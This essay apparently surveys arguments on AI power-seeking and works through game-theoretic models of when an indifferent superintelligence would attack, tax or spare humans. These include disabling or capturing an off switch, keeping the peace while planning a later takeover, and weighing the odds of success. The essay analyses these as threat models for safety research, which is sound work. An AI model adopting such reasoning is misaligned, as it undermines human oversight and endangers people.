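The choice between A and the other three outcomes needs permuted inclusion, since going right doesn't offer A itself. The agent is more likely to go right in that example, but extra options don't always make a choice more likely. Suppose every available lottery gives a 1/6 chance of outcome 3. Going up gives a 1/2 chance of outcome 1 and a 1/3 chance of outcome 2. Going down offers two lotteries, one with a 1/3 chance of outcome 1 and a 1/2 chance of outcome 2, and the other with chances of 1/6 and 2/3. Down has more options, and the first is a copy of the lottery from going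 up with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 will go up, and one with the opposite preference will go down, so a random agent is equally likely to do either.

Inclusion and interiority also rarely apply to real choices, because almost anything an agent does closes off some possibilities. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what random agents will choose.

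The proof compares two kinds of power. Suppose there are four outcomes. A shield lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. A lever lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one should take the shield, which guarantees a good outcome, whereas the lever would leave a 1/6 chance of the bad one. An agent that is happy with only one outcome should take the lever, which gives it a 1/2 chance of success instead of 1/3.

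Most agents will take the shield if most are easy to please, and the lever if most are hard to please. Tarsney's assumptions about random goals allow either kind of population, so any ranking of the shield and the lever by power would give the wrong prediction for some population of agents.

An important exception involves absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than to have it, whatever the agent wants, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of getting such power, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would lose too much by trying. Convergence may predict rather little in a world where even the strongest agents can't hope for such power, and where seeking power is risky and closes off other good options.

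### The sceptics

Tarsney was responding partly to the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who warned that it is easy to prove that power is useful if one defines it as the ability to achieve one's ends at no cost. Tarsney replies that his results still imply something about behaviour, because an agent that values power may accept costs or risks to get it.

Gallow's own analysis of agents with random desires supports a more modest convergence. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, summarises it as a bias towards keeping options open, keeping one's present aims and leaving less of the future to chance. Gallow found no similar bias towards survival. He also pointed out that disempowering humanity might close off options by leaving an agent with fewer others to interact with. Tarsney mentions the philosopher Nate Sharadin as a sceptic about convergence arguments in general.

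Thorstad's main objection is that the power-seeking theorems don't come close to showing that agents will pursue power to the extreme of disempowering humanity. Even people who would rob a bank hardly ever try to take over the world, so an argument that AI will disempower humanity has to show more than that agents will seek some power. Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open, infer that agents will avoid shutdown, and only conjecture that they will take resources from others.

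He also has a good objection to counting options. Suppose the shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in forever but never leave, and in each state the agent does something harmless like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there. Either this is an easy way to make dangerous machines harmless, or the implication is wrong because all those states are practically the same, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what agents want.

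The second answer seems better, and it also changes the simple example. If B, C and D differ only in the colour of a wall, and few agents care about the colour, the chance that the agent goes right falls from three in four to about one in two.

Thorstad also objects that shuffling an agent's rewards reveals little about the agent. If a machine values being shut down more than anything else, it will shut down, even if most rearrangements of its values would make it resist. The rearrangements matter only if its designers could easily have given it one of those other sets of values by mistake. Thorstad says that showing this would require an argument about how people build and train AI, which the theorems don't provide.

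He also objects that the theorems concern agents with little moral understanding or motivation. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that it understood what was wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence about how a capable agent would act. The objection matters for forecasts about real AI systems, but not for the factory agent.

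### The human off switch

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) defends convergence without relying on counting goals. If people can switch an agent off or change its goal, they might do so before it has finished. That lowers the expected success of almost any goal that takes time, so the agent would gain if people became less likely to intervene. Clark argues that Gallow's criticisms of random desires therefore don't apply.

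The argument leaves open what the agent will do about it. Clark lists removal, compliance, making itself indispensable and influence, and says that the agent will compare their prices. Suppose the factory would make 200 million paperclips, but there is a 20% chance that the town will switch it off before it makes any. These are its prospects if influence means winning over the few officials who control the switch:

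| Response | Cost in paperclips | Remaining risk | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing** | 0 | 20% | 160 million |
| **Disable the switch by force** | 60 million | 0% | 140 million |
| **Do what the town wants** | 10 million | 5% | 180.5 million |
| **Win over the officials** | 5 million | 2% | 191.1 million |

With these invented numbers, force is the worst choice. Compliance is better than doing nothing, so the incentive that Clark describes can lead to cooperation, but quietly capturing the officials is better than complying.

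Clark argues that even an agent that cares about human welfare may want to do this. Suppose a hundred people control the switch on behalf of a million. An agent that adds up everyone's welfare would count the harm to those hundred, but they make up only one ten-thousandth of the total.

The conclusion is different for an agent that thinks its overseers might be right to correct it, because that agent has a reason to keep them in charge. Clark's argument explicitly excludes such agents. Clark also concedes that the argument shows the direction of an incentive but not its size, so it doesn't predict what an agent will do.

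### When others respond

Most of these results concern a single agent in a world that doesn't adapt to it. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, what happens next in a region depends only on its current state and what the agent does there, so a town in one region can't react when the agent ruins a town in another. Reputation could be modeled as one of the agent's resources, but then a plan that used it up would no longer be a "cheap lunch". Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model handles other agents only if the main agent can already predict the results of dealing with them.

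This matters because an extra option never hurts an agent on its own, which can always ignore it, but can hurt an agent that deals with others. Suppose the town decides first whether to supply power. If it refuses, each side gets 1. If it agrees, the factory can either keep its word, which gives each side 3, or seize the land, which gives the factory 5 and the town 0. The factory would seize the land, so the town refuses. But if a fence that the factory can't cross protects the land, the town agrees, and the factory gets 3 instead of 1 because it no longer has the option to seize the land.

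Tarsney's theorems are consistent with this, because his lotteries account for how everyone else will behave. With the fence in place, the factory can bring about an outcome that it couldn't before. It may have become more powerful in Tarsney's sense, although most people would probably say it had given up some power.

One agent can sometimes have power without reducing another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could have whatever toppings she asked for. Each has absolute power over the order. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others can't prevent it. An agent that seeks power will then also seek, to some extent, to disempower others. Tarsney leaves the exact conditions for this to later work.

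### Whether cooperation is a convergent means

A good reputation is plausibly a form of power in this broad sense. A factory that people trust can borrow machinery, buy on credit and find partners for projects it couldn't manage alone, which would help it make almost anything. But to keep its reputation, it has to leave the ore in the ground. Seizing the land and keeping its reputation each make possible some outcomes that the other rules out, so Tarsney's definitions probably can't rank them, and knowing that the factory wants power doesn't reveal which it will choose.

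Trust is also valuable to an agent that intends to abuse it, because the more the town relies on the factory, the more the factory can take in a single betrayal.

Waser and Hall, whom Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss, nevertheless argued that cooperation is itself a convergent means. Waser held that intelligent systems must become ethical because cooperation and trade serve almost any goal, and Hall expected powerful machines to behave ethically so that they could gain from trade.

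Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that their agent will trade only while trade gains it more than force would. They think Waser's view is reasonable for a machine that isn't much stronger than humanity as a whole, but not for one that no one could stop from rearranging the Earth. They also reject the hope that such a machine would leave people alone because there is more energy in space. A square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on it hold about 100 million joules. The machine could collect this energy as well as whatever it found elsewhere, unless doing so took more resources than it yielded.

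By Bostrom's definition, a convergent means has to help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Cooperation helps with many goals, since productive neighbours can help an agent make paperclips, calculate pi or win at chess. The range of situations is narrower, because cooperation stops being useful when the agent can replace its partners or take what they have at little risk. But seizing power is limited in the same way, since it stops being useful when others can inflict large enough losses on an agent that tries it.

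A version of the earlier example roughly shows how much depends on other people's response. Suppose random agents value each outcome independently, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Seizing power lets an agent choose between three outcomes, but others may retaliate and leave it with a value of 0. Cooperating leads to one certain outcome. Three-quarters of the agents seize power if there is no risk of retaliation, and half do if the risk is one in three.

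If cooperation instead lets an agent choose between two outcomes, because partners make more things possible, a risk of about 9% is enough to make half of the agents cooperate. But if seizing power would let an agent choose between 99 outcomes, the risk would have to be about 29%. Real goals won't follow this distribution, so the exact percentages mean little, but the calculation shows how agents with equally random goals can mostly cooperate or mostly seize power, depending on the situation.

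Gallow's biases also give an agent reasons both to keep people around and able to act, because they are a source of options, and to control them, because they are unpredictable and the agent wants to leave less to chance. Which reason is stronger depends on what people can still offer a much more powerful agent and how hard it would be to subdue them. Researchers try to work this out with explicit models of humans and AI.

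## Models of trade and predation between humans and a stronger AI

One such model compares only the value to an AI of peace, of a successful takeover and of a failed one. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that this comparison is the key to whether an AI indifferent to people will attack them. Omohundro's drives look less dangerous in an AI that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it, because such an AI is less likely to succeed and has less reason to fight when it could cooperate.

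### The takeover threshold

Suppose takeover is worth 100 to the AI, peace 30 and failure 0. An attack that succeeds with probability *p* is worth 100*p* on average, so attacking is better than peace once *p* is above 30%. In general, the threshold is

(peace − failure) / (takeover − failure).

People can raise the threshold by making peace more valuable to the AI. If they doubled the value of peace from 30 to 60, the AI would need a better than 60% chance of success. Leniency towards a defeated AI lowers the threshold. If peace were still worth 30 and people confined a defeated AI but let it keep 10, the threshold would fall to 20/90, or about 22%. If the AI expects people to replace it whatever it does, peace and failure are both worth 0, so any chance of success is enough.

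Shulman suggests building AIs whose demands people could satisfy with few resources. An AI that got 99 out of a possible 100 units of utility from a single data centre would attack only if it were more than 99% sure of winning. He also suggests that people commit to narrowing the gap between an AI's payoffs from peace and from takeover, though they face the commitment problem Fearon described.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) derives a threshold for when an AI would confront humans, based on its discount factor, the chance that they will shut it down and what it would lose by confronting them. In a simple version, a more patient AI, meaning one with a higher discount factor, would attack at lower odds of success. Suppose an AI produces 1 unit a year for as long as it runs. With a discount factor of 0.99, its future output is worth 100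 if nobody can shut it down, but only about 50 if there is a 1% chance of shutdown each year, so it would attack if it had a slightly better than even chance of removing the threat for good. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two values are 10 and 9.2, and it would need a 92% chance.

The same paper proves that if the AI loses nothing by attempting a takeover, no stable cooperative equilibrium exists, because people who understand its incentives will act first.

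As with Bostrom's pi-calculating agent, early good conduct is a poor guide to later conduct. In the original example, an AI whose attack would have a 29% chance of success does not attack, whether or not it cares about people, but an indifferent AI does attack if the chance is 31%.

Even when its chance of success is above the threshold at which attacking beats permanent peace, the AI may prefer to wait. Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 and a failed one nothing, while peace brings the AI 3 a year, or 30 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. The AI has a 40% chance of success today and expects a 90% chance in five years. Attacking now is worth 40, but five years of peace followed by an attack are worth about 65, so the AI keeps the peace for five years with the intention of attacking afterward.

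An AI may also have a reason to attack soon. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that people might soon create another superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person), and that the existing one doesn't control when. If the AI expects the new one to reduce the value of peace from 30 to 10, it will attack if its chance of winning is above 10%.

### Taxing instead of seizing

When an AI is almost certain to win, the takeover threshold no longer protects anyone, but the AI still has to decide whether to take everything at once. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own, to make paperclips. He begins with a case in which the owners can punish theft, then weakens their position step by step.

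While people can still punish the AI, it chooses whether to buy zinc or steal it, and they then decide whether to respond to a theft with penalties such as fines or limits on its electricity. Suppose a theft costs people 50 and responding costs them 30. They will respond, so the AI does better to buy. If the theft costs them only 10, they will not respond, and the AI steals. Thompson accepts that people might tolerate some harm from an AI, just as societies tolerate some crime. An AI that can choose the size of its thefts therefore has reason to keep each one just below the level at which people would respond.

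He next supposes that no government can punish the AI, but that equally strong AIs control neighbouring regions. If the local AI takes everything, people move to a region whose AI takes less. A patient AI will therefore take only part of their output.

This protects only what people can carry away. The farmers in the earlier example can move away from the factory, but they can't take the ore with them. The protection also lasts only while the AIs keep competing. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, suggests that they might instead build a single successor to pursue a combination of their goals.

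If there is only one AI and people can't escape it, Thompson argues that it has a stake in their productivity, because it can take a share of whatever they make. He borrows the idea from the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats. Suppose the AI gets *S* by seizing everything now and *s* in each later year, because people who expect to lose their output produce less. If it taxes them instead, leaving enough that they keep working, it gets *T* every year. Taxing is at least as good when

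*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 100, *s* is 10 and *T* is 40, the AI gains 60 this year by seizing but loses 30 in every later year. The condition becomes 90δ ≥ 60, so the AI taxes if its discount factor is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, because it has no natural lifespan and can make backup copies of itself.

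The result changes if the AI doesn't need people to do the producing. After seizing everything, it could put machines on their land and in their mines. The more these machines bring in, the more patience it takes to make taxing worthwhile:

| Yearly gain after seizure (*s*) | Discount factor needed for taxing |
|---|---|
| **10** | 0.67 |
| **25** | 0.80 |
| **35** | 0.92 |
| **40** | None is high enough |
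| **60** | None is high enough |

If machines bring in 60 a year, the AI does better every year by seizing than by taxing. At a discount factor of 0.9, seizing is worth 640 and taxing is worth 400, and the gap grows if the AI is more patient.

Thompson rules this case out by assuming that *T* is larger than *s*. That may be true at first, but the AI can use its tax revenue to build the machines. At a discount factor of 0.9, it will switch from taxing to seizing once the machines could bring in more than about 33 a year.

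Taxes in this model also fund things people want only when those things benefit the AI. Thompson compares the AI to a rational slave-owner, who would provide food, healthcare and education if they raised long-run output. Such an owner has reason to avoid cruelty only when it isn't profitable, and no reason to support people who can't work.

He adds that the AI might commit to taking a smaller share. Suppose people who fear confiscation produce 80 and the AI takes half, or 40. If a firm promise to take only 45% persuaded them to produce 100, the AI would get 45. Since nobody could punish the AI for breaking its promise, people would believe the promise only if they thought the AI had more to gain from their future work than from a sudden seizure.

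### Payment in advance

In Thompson's bleakest case, an AI will have only one opportunity to take anything, so it has no stake in future output. People respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves little to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay people in advance to produce it. Thompson adapts this from the economist Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial Africa.

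Suppose the goods will be worth 50 to the AI when they arrive, and it could get 30 now by ignoring people and doing something else. The AI pays in advance if its discount factor for the wait is at least 0.6. People then deliver, because if they didn't, the AI would take what little they have.

This arrangement is more stable than a strike, which fails when enough workers go back to work. Anyone who produces a surplus without payment loses it, so each person has their own reason not to produce one.

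But the AI in this model can only steal, trade or ignore people. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that a stronger party needn't compensate people if it can force them to produce what it wants. Adding forced labor to the model would remove much of people's bargaining power, unless forced workers were hard to supervise or did much worse work. Withholding work also doesn't protect land and ore, which exist whether or not anyone works.

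Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't impose sanctions, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. The case with machines in the table above is a counterexample, because a patient AI seizes everything in it. Patience protects people only while they are worth more to the AI than whatever would replace them.

He also considers a self-sufficient AI that harms people as a side effect, for instance through pollution, and suggests that people might pay it to stop. They would first have to find something it wanted, which may be difficult if it really is self-sufficient.

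### Contracts and property for AIs

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) focuses on AIs that are too strong to control reliably but not strong enough to be sure of overpowering humanity. Today's law treats an AI as its maker's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather replace it with one that shares 80%, and the law would help the company do so. The AI therefore has reason to resist, and people have reason to subdue any AI that might resist. Each side also has reason to disable the other permanently, because a partly beaten opponent could strike back.

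Salib and Goldstein represent this as a prisoner's dilemma. "Attack" includes shutting the AI down or retraining it, and the AI's payoff comes first:

| | People leave the AI alone | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI leaves people alone** | 3000, 3000 | 0, 5000 |
| **AI attacks** | 5000, 0 | 1000, 1000 |

Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000. Threatening the AI with legal penalties doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

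An obvious remedy is to give the AI a right not to be shut down or reprogrammed, though people could still make it work for them. In the model, this raises the AI's payoff for obeying people who exploit it from 0 to 1,500, and lowers those people's payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI now obeys, since rebelling against people who exploit it would bring it only 1,000, and people exploit it, since leaving it alone would bring them only 3,000.

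This peace is fragile. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no division would satisfy both sides. The arrangement would also be upset if people, out of kindness, stopped exploiting the AI and left it alone, because it could then get 5,000 by attacking them.

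The AI also cannot rely on people to respect the right. Any improvement in its treatment reduces their share, so they are always tempted to withdraw it. If the AI is growing stronger, they have a further reason to attack before it becomes too strong, and an AI that expects this will attack first.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. But courts could enforce ordinary bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. Without a court, a trade in their example has the same payoffs as the factory's agreement with the town. If a court makes cheaters pay damages, the payoff for cheating an honest partner falls from 5 to 2, so both sides keep the bargain.

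Each trade thus gives both sides 3 instead of 1, and these gains accumulate. In the table, a one-sided attack is worth 2,000 more than peace, so without discounting, peace would be more attractive if the two sides expected more than a thousand further trades. At an annual discount factor of 0.99, they would need to expect more than ten trades a year forever.

Even then, trade only turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects the other to attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back.

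Property would also make Thompson's sanctions more useful, since an AI with savings and a future has something to lose. Salib and Goldstein think AIs must have these rights before the law can impose duties on them.

They don't claim that the rights would prevent every conflict. An AI much stronger than humanity might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. Their model also treats humanity as one player, although they point out that a company shutting down an AI gets the benefit while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. One company could therefore start a conflict that humanity as a whole wanted to avoid.

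People may also be tempted to break their side of the bargain. A reader commenting on *Beyond Control*, a case for AI rights, asked why people wouldn't pass a law confiscating the wealth of rich AIs. The main reason not to is that they would lose trade with the AIs, so people's restraint, like the AI's, depends on how valuable that trade is. For the AI to hold back, trade has to be worth more to it than what machines could make with people's resources after a takeover.

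### What people would have left to trade

Economists generally expect some gain from trade even with a partner who is better at everything. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates this with two countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 hotdogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45, and each still has 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

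Sylvania is worse at making both, but its disadvantage is smaller in hotdogs, so economists say it has a comparative advantage in hotdogs. Thompson uses this idea to explain why a superintelligence might leave zinc production to people. Even if it could make zinc more cheaply than they can, its computing power might be worth far more when used for something else, such as designing spacecraft. Salib and Goldstein likewise think comparative advantage could keep people useful to AIs long after AIs surpass them at every valuable task.

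The hotdog example assumes that the Sylvanians survive and keep their country. *On comparative advantage and AGI* observes that comparative advantage shows who should do which task to maximise output, but not what anyone gets paid. Suppose a person needs 10 units of energy to stay alive and makes goods worth 5 to the AI. With the same energy, the AI could run machines that make goods worth 1,000. It will outbid the person for energy up to a price of 100 a unit. At that price, the person's whole output buys one-twentieth of a unit.

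Supporters of the argument concede much of this. *AGI will not make labor worthless* accepts that comparative advantage guarantees that people will have work, but not that they will earn enough to eat. It bases its optimism on history and on the many ways people and AIs are imperfect substitutes. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* notes that the economics writer Noah Smith, who defends the argument, accepts that it could fail if people and AIs compete for a scarce resource such as energy. It adds that human jobs might change too fast for people to keep up.

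Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies their book. They argue that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem a superintelligence might have. In chess, a person working with a machine now does worse than the machine alone. Even if a superintelligence wanted a variety of opinions, it could design AIs that differed from each other more than people do and used less energy.

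*But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares people to horses, whose numbers fell by more than 80% from their peak around 1910 as cars replaced them. Some horses survived because they were still useful, and others because people liked them. The piece doubts that people could stay useful, because a superintelligence could put the matter and energy that sustain them to better use.

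The horse comparison is strong evidence that comparative advantage isn't enough by itself, but weaker evidence about what AIs would do, because horses owned nothing and couldn't bargain. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) disputes the similar claim that people don't trade with ants because ants have nothing to offer and, if they did, people could take it. *Comparative advantage and AI* argues that the usual barrier to trade is coordination, not power. People and AIs can at least talk to each other. But being able to make deals doesn't guarantee that a deal takes fewer resources than the alternatives, and one reply in the same discussion is that people might wipe out mosquitoes even if they could trade with them.

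*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* combines the argument about resources with the takeover threshold. If people already have some protection against seizure, an AI that is better at everything will still trade with them. If they don't, it may try to seize their resources even with one chance in fifty thousand of success. If the AI would lose only the trade by failing, the attempt is worthwhile when the resources are worth more than fifty thousand times as much to it as the trade.

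### Whether AIs would respect human property

A person who can't earn enough to buy energy could still live well by owning a power station and selling part of its output. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Give AIs a stake in the future* that once AIs outcompete people economically, people's whole stake in the future will depend on laws, contracts and property rights surviving. He wants AIs to benefit from these institutions so that the AIs have a reason to preserve them.

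*The case for AI property rights* argues that AIs might leave human property alone because, if they took everything from people, each AI would have to wonder whether it was next. On this view, property rights come more from the logic of coordination than from human values, so even AIs without cooperative values could respect them.

*If Anyone Builds It* replies that AIs could respect one another's property and ignore everybody else's, just as people don't consider a man a thief for taking eggs from a hen. AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds to check who is trustworthy, but people couldn't take part in these checks. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a world where people keep legal control over superintelligences to a city whose laws put mice in charge. They don't expect the mice to keep power, though they can't predict when the mice would be overthrown.

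An AI's fear of becoming the next target after humans should matter most when AIs differ greatly in strength and can't read each other's intentions. A weaker AI then has reason to oppose any rule that lets the strong take from the weak. But the AIs could adopt a narrower rule that allows taking only from people, since all of them could easily tell people from AIs. The argument from precedent therefore works only if the AIs have some reason to doubt that the rule would stay limited to people, such as expecting the strongest AI to extend it later to weaker AIs.

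### Sunlight and rivals

Like Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Yudkowsky rejects the hope that a superintelligence would spare the Earth because there is more energy in space. He calculates that the Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and compares asking for that share to asking a man with $170 billion for $77. The man can easily afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to pay. People could buy the sunlight only if they could use it to make something worth more to the superintelligence than what it could make with the same light.

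This is a good reply to the claim that abundance alone would protect people, but it assumes that the superintelligence risks nothing by taking the light. Suppose it could have the rest of the Sun's output peacefully, while a failed attack would leave it with nothing. By Shulman's comparison, it should then spare the Earth, even without cooperative values, if an attack had more than about a one in two billion chance of failing.

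That calculation leaves out what people might do later. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would prefer, in the long run, to share the universe's resources with as few other superintelligences as possible. A coalition of superintelligences would have the same reason to keep newcomers out. If there is a one in a million chance that people will build a rival that takes half of everything, the expected loss is one part in two million, about a thousand times what the superintelligence would give up by leaving the Earth its sunlight.

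Shulman's easily satisfied AI would have less to fear from a rival, because it wants so little. Yudkowsky argues that even if such AIs were built, more ambitious ones would probably follow. If an AI escaped to the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company that made it would consider it a failure and build another, because companies profit from AIs that work tenaciously on hard problems. Even an undemanding AI might find it convenient to build a more ambitious one to serve it.

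A superintelligence that wanted to prevent rivals might not have to kill anyone. It could leave people their sunlight and take away their means of building advanced AI.

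## How far prudence coincides with ethics

A superintelligence that left people their sunlight only because taking it was slightly too risky would be doing what most moral views require, at least on that point and for the time being. That is enough for the rationality claim, but the ethics claim requires prudence and ethics to agree much more widely, including on how to treat people the superintelligence has no reason to fear.

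### The reconciliation project

Gregory Kavka, the philosopher who objected to Hobbes's reply to the Foole, called the attempt to show that morality serves each person's own interests the "reconciliation project". Its most ambitious version would show that every agent, in every situation, does best for itself by doing what morality requires. A more modest version would show that most people in an ordinary society do best with a general policy of behaving morally. Reputation and repeated dealings make the modest version plausible. But even if it succeeded completely, it would not cover the factory agent, which has no friends to lose and no conscience, and may become far stronger than its neighbours.

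How far prudence and morality coincide also depends on what one counts as each. Fremstedal (2017) doubts that anyone can say much about how the two relate without making assumptions about their content. They nearly coincide if injustice ruins the soul, as Socrates held, or if morality contains only rules that benefit everyone who follows them.

Contractarians, who base morality on what people could rationally agree to, rely on something like the second idea. *Justice, Reasons, and Moral Standing* (2009) defends a theory of justice as mutual advantage and admits that it would revise ordinary morality. Moehler, also a contractarian, grants that any attempt to derive moral conclusions from rational choice theory alone would raise many doubts.

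### Those with nothing to offer

Kavka found a serious difficulty for the project, "the problem of group egoism". As *Justice, Reasons, and Moral Standing* explains, everyone needs cooperation from some other people, but not from all of them. The members of a powerful group can cooperate with each other and need nothing from a weak group. If reciprocity is the only reason to follow moral rules, those rules protect only people who can reciprocate.

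The village downstream of the factory is in this position. Suppose a filter would keep the factory's waste out of the village's water but reduce its output by a million paperclips a year. The villagers can't cut the power and have nothing to sell, so the factory doesn't install the filter. It might install it if the townspeople had relatives in the village and threatened to cut the power to protect them. But then the village would be safe only because the townspeople cared about it, so its protection would still depend on somebody's cooperative values.

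In 1990 the philosopher Allen Buchanan criticised "justice as reciprocity", his name for the view that only people who can contribute to a cooperative arrangement have claims of justice on it. The alternative is that people have such claims because of what they are like, for instance because they have needs or can suffer. Buchanan also pointed out that whether someone can contribute depends partly on how the arrangement works. A person who can't read can contribute less to an economy based on paperwork than to one based on farming. Those who design the economy therefore help to decide who can contribute, and it's hard to believe that their choice can't itself be just or unjust.

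Hume had accepted something close to the view Buchanan attacked. He imagined creatures that live among people and can reason, but are too weak to resist or to make anyone regret mistreating them. He thought that kindness would require us to treat them gently, but that justice would not apply. Stark (2009) finds a similar idea in John Rawls, who assumed that justice holds between people of roughly equal ability. People dealing with a much stronger AI might be in the position of Hume's creatures, and an AI without cooperative values would have none of the kindness he relied on.

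Animals are the clearest existing example of where prudence and ethics diverge. A farmer who wants only profit has a reason to keep a pig alive until it is heavy enough to sell, but no reason to keep it comfortable unless comfort makes it grow. Future people can't reward or punish anyone alive today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* adds that present decisions affect which people will exist at all, as when a student exchange programme brings together couples who later have children. This makes it hard to say who the other party to an agreement with the future would be. Gauthier accepted that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

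In *Applied ethics*, Eggers offers contractarians a way to include those who can't consent. Because the contract is only hypothetical, we can ask what they would agree to if they could. This may be a good method for working out what morality requires, but it gives the factory no reason to comply, because the village can't withdraw from a hypothetical agreement and leave the factory worse off. In *Religious conflict and moral consensus*, Eggers tentatively concludes that the philosophical advantages of a Hobbesian foundation don't make up for how far the resulting theory departs from common-sense morality.

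### Terms that follow strength

Even people who have something to offer may get very little for it. Thompson's taxing AI, for example, has reason to leave people only what they need to stay productive.

Suppose the factory and the town would each produce 30 a year if the other didn't exist, and can produce 100 together. If they split the gain of 40 equally, each ends up with 50. Now suppose the factory first seizes the farmland, so that without a deal it would produce 45 and the town only 5. Together they can still produce 100, so the gain is now 50, and splitting it equally gives the factory 70 and the town 30. Both do better than they would without a deal, and if they are patient enough, the deal can last indefinitely.

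Gauthier tried to rule out such deals with a proviso adapted from John Locke, which forbids people to better their own position by worsening someone else's, except to avoid a loss of their own. A person's position is worsened if they end up worse off than they would have been in the other's absence. In this example, bargaining has to start from 30 each, so the fair outcome is 50 each.

Gauthier claims that the proviso is rational as well as fair, because people who accept terms based on past plunder encourage others to plunder them. If the factory is sure that the town will refuse to deal after a seizure, it expects 45 from seizing the land and 50 from not seizing it, so it leaves the land alone. But once the land is gone, refusing costs the town 25 a year, and the factory may doubt that the town will refuse. The factory does better to seize the land if there is more than a 20% chance that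 the town will give in.

If the factory could instead make 60 a year from the seized land without any help, it would seize the land even if the town were certain to refuse. Self-interest therefore supports the proviso only when the strong gain more from willing partners than from plunder, and the proviso is most needed when they don't. The proviso is attractive as a moral rule but incomplete, since it forbids plunder without requiring anyone to help people who can't support themselves. *Morality and rationality* (2005) concludes that Hobbes, Hume and Gauthier all fail to reconcile morality with the pursuit of self-interest.

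### Partners in crime

In Tucker's story of the two prisoners, cooperating means keeping quiet. If the prisoners are guilty, the public may be better off when both confess. The prisoner's dilemma and the folk theorem include only the players' payoffs.

The factory and the town could therefore cooperate perfectly with each other at other people's expense. Suppose they agree to dump their waste in a lake that a third community fishes, which raises each one's payoff from 1 to 3 and lowers the fishermen's by 10. Firms that agree to keep prices high harm their customers in a similar way. Patience, good records and reliable punishment help to sustain these arrangements, as they do honest trade. In such cases, ethics may require a player to defect, for instance by telling the fishermen, but its partner's threat to punish defection gives it a selfish reason not to.

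### Working out what a goal means

These gaps would matter less if any sufficiently capable agent came to care about the people in them. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that this might happen. He starts from the vagueness of most goals. An agent that wants to maximise paperclips has to decide whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts, and whether anything still counts once there is no paper left to clip. Programmers can't settle every question like this in advance, so the agent has to work out for itself what its goal is.

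It is hard to see what standard an agent could use to correct its paperclip goal. If it corrects the goal to suit a deeper one, the deeper goal was its final goal all along, and if it has no deeper goal, the correction is arbitrary. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard. The agent adjusts its beliefs and possible goals until they fit together, without treating any of them as fixed.

An agent's plans also have to fit with those of its future selves. Petersen borrows a character called Hortense from the philosopher Sharon Street. Like Parfit's man, Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books surgery for a Tuesday and saves money on the anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when the day comes, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. This is a good reason to doubt Bostrom's view that such a person could be an excellent planner.

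A machine that can copy itself will find no sharp line between a future self, a copy and a successor that carries on its projects. Petersen extends this to the machine's designers, whose purposes help determine its goal, and then to everyone else, because the designers' goals have no sharp boundary with other people's. He argues that an agent that tries to make all these goals cohere is reasoning ethically, so a machine designed to make paperclips will make ones that people can use.

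Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%. That is roughly the chance that six independent steps would all hold if each were 82% likely. He accepts that his argument may fail for a goal simple enough to specify completely, such as making as many objects as possible of a certain alloy, shape and size.

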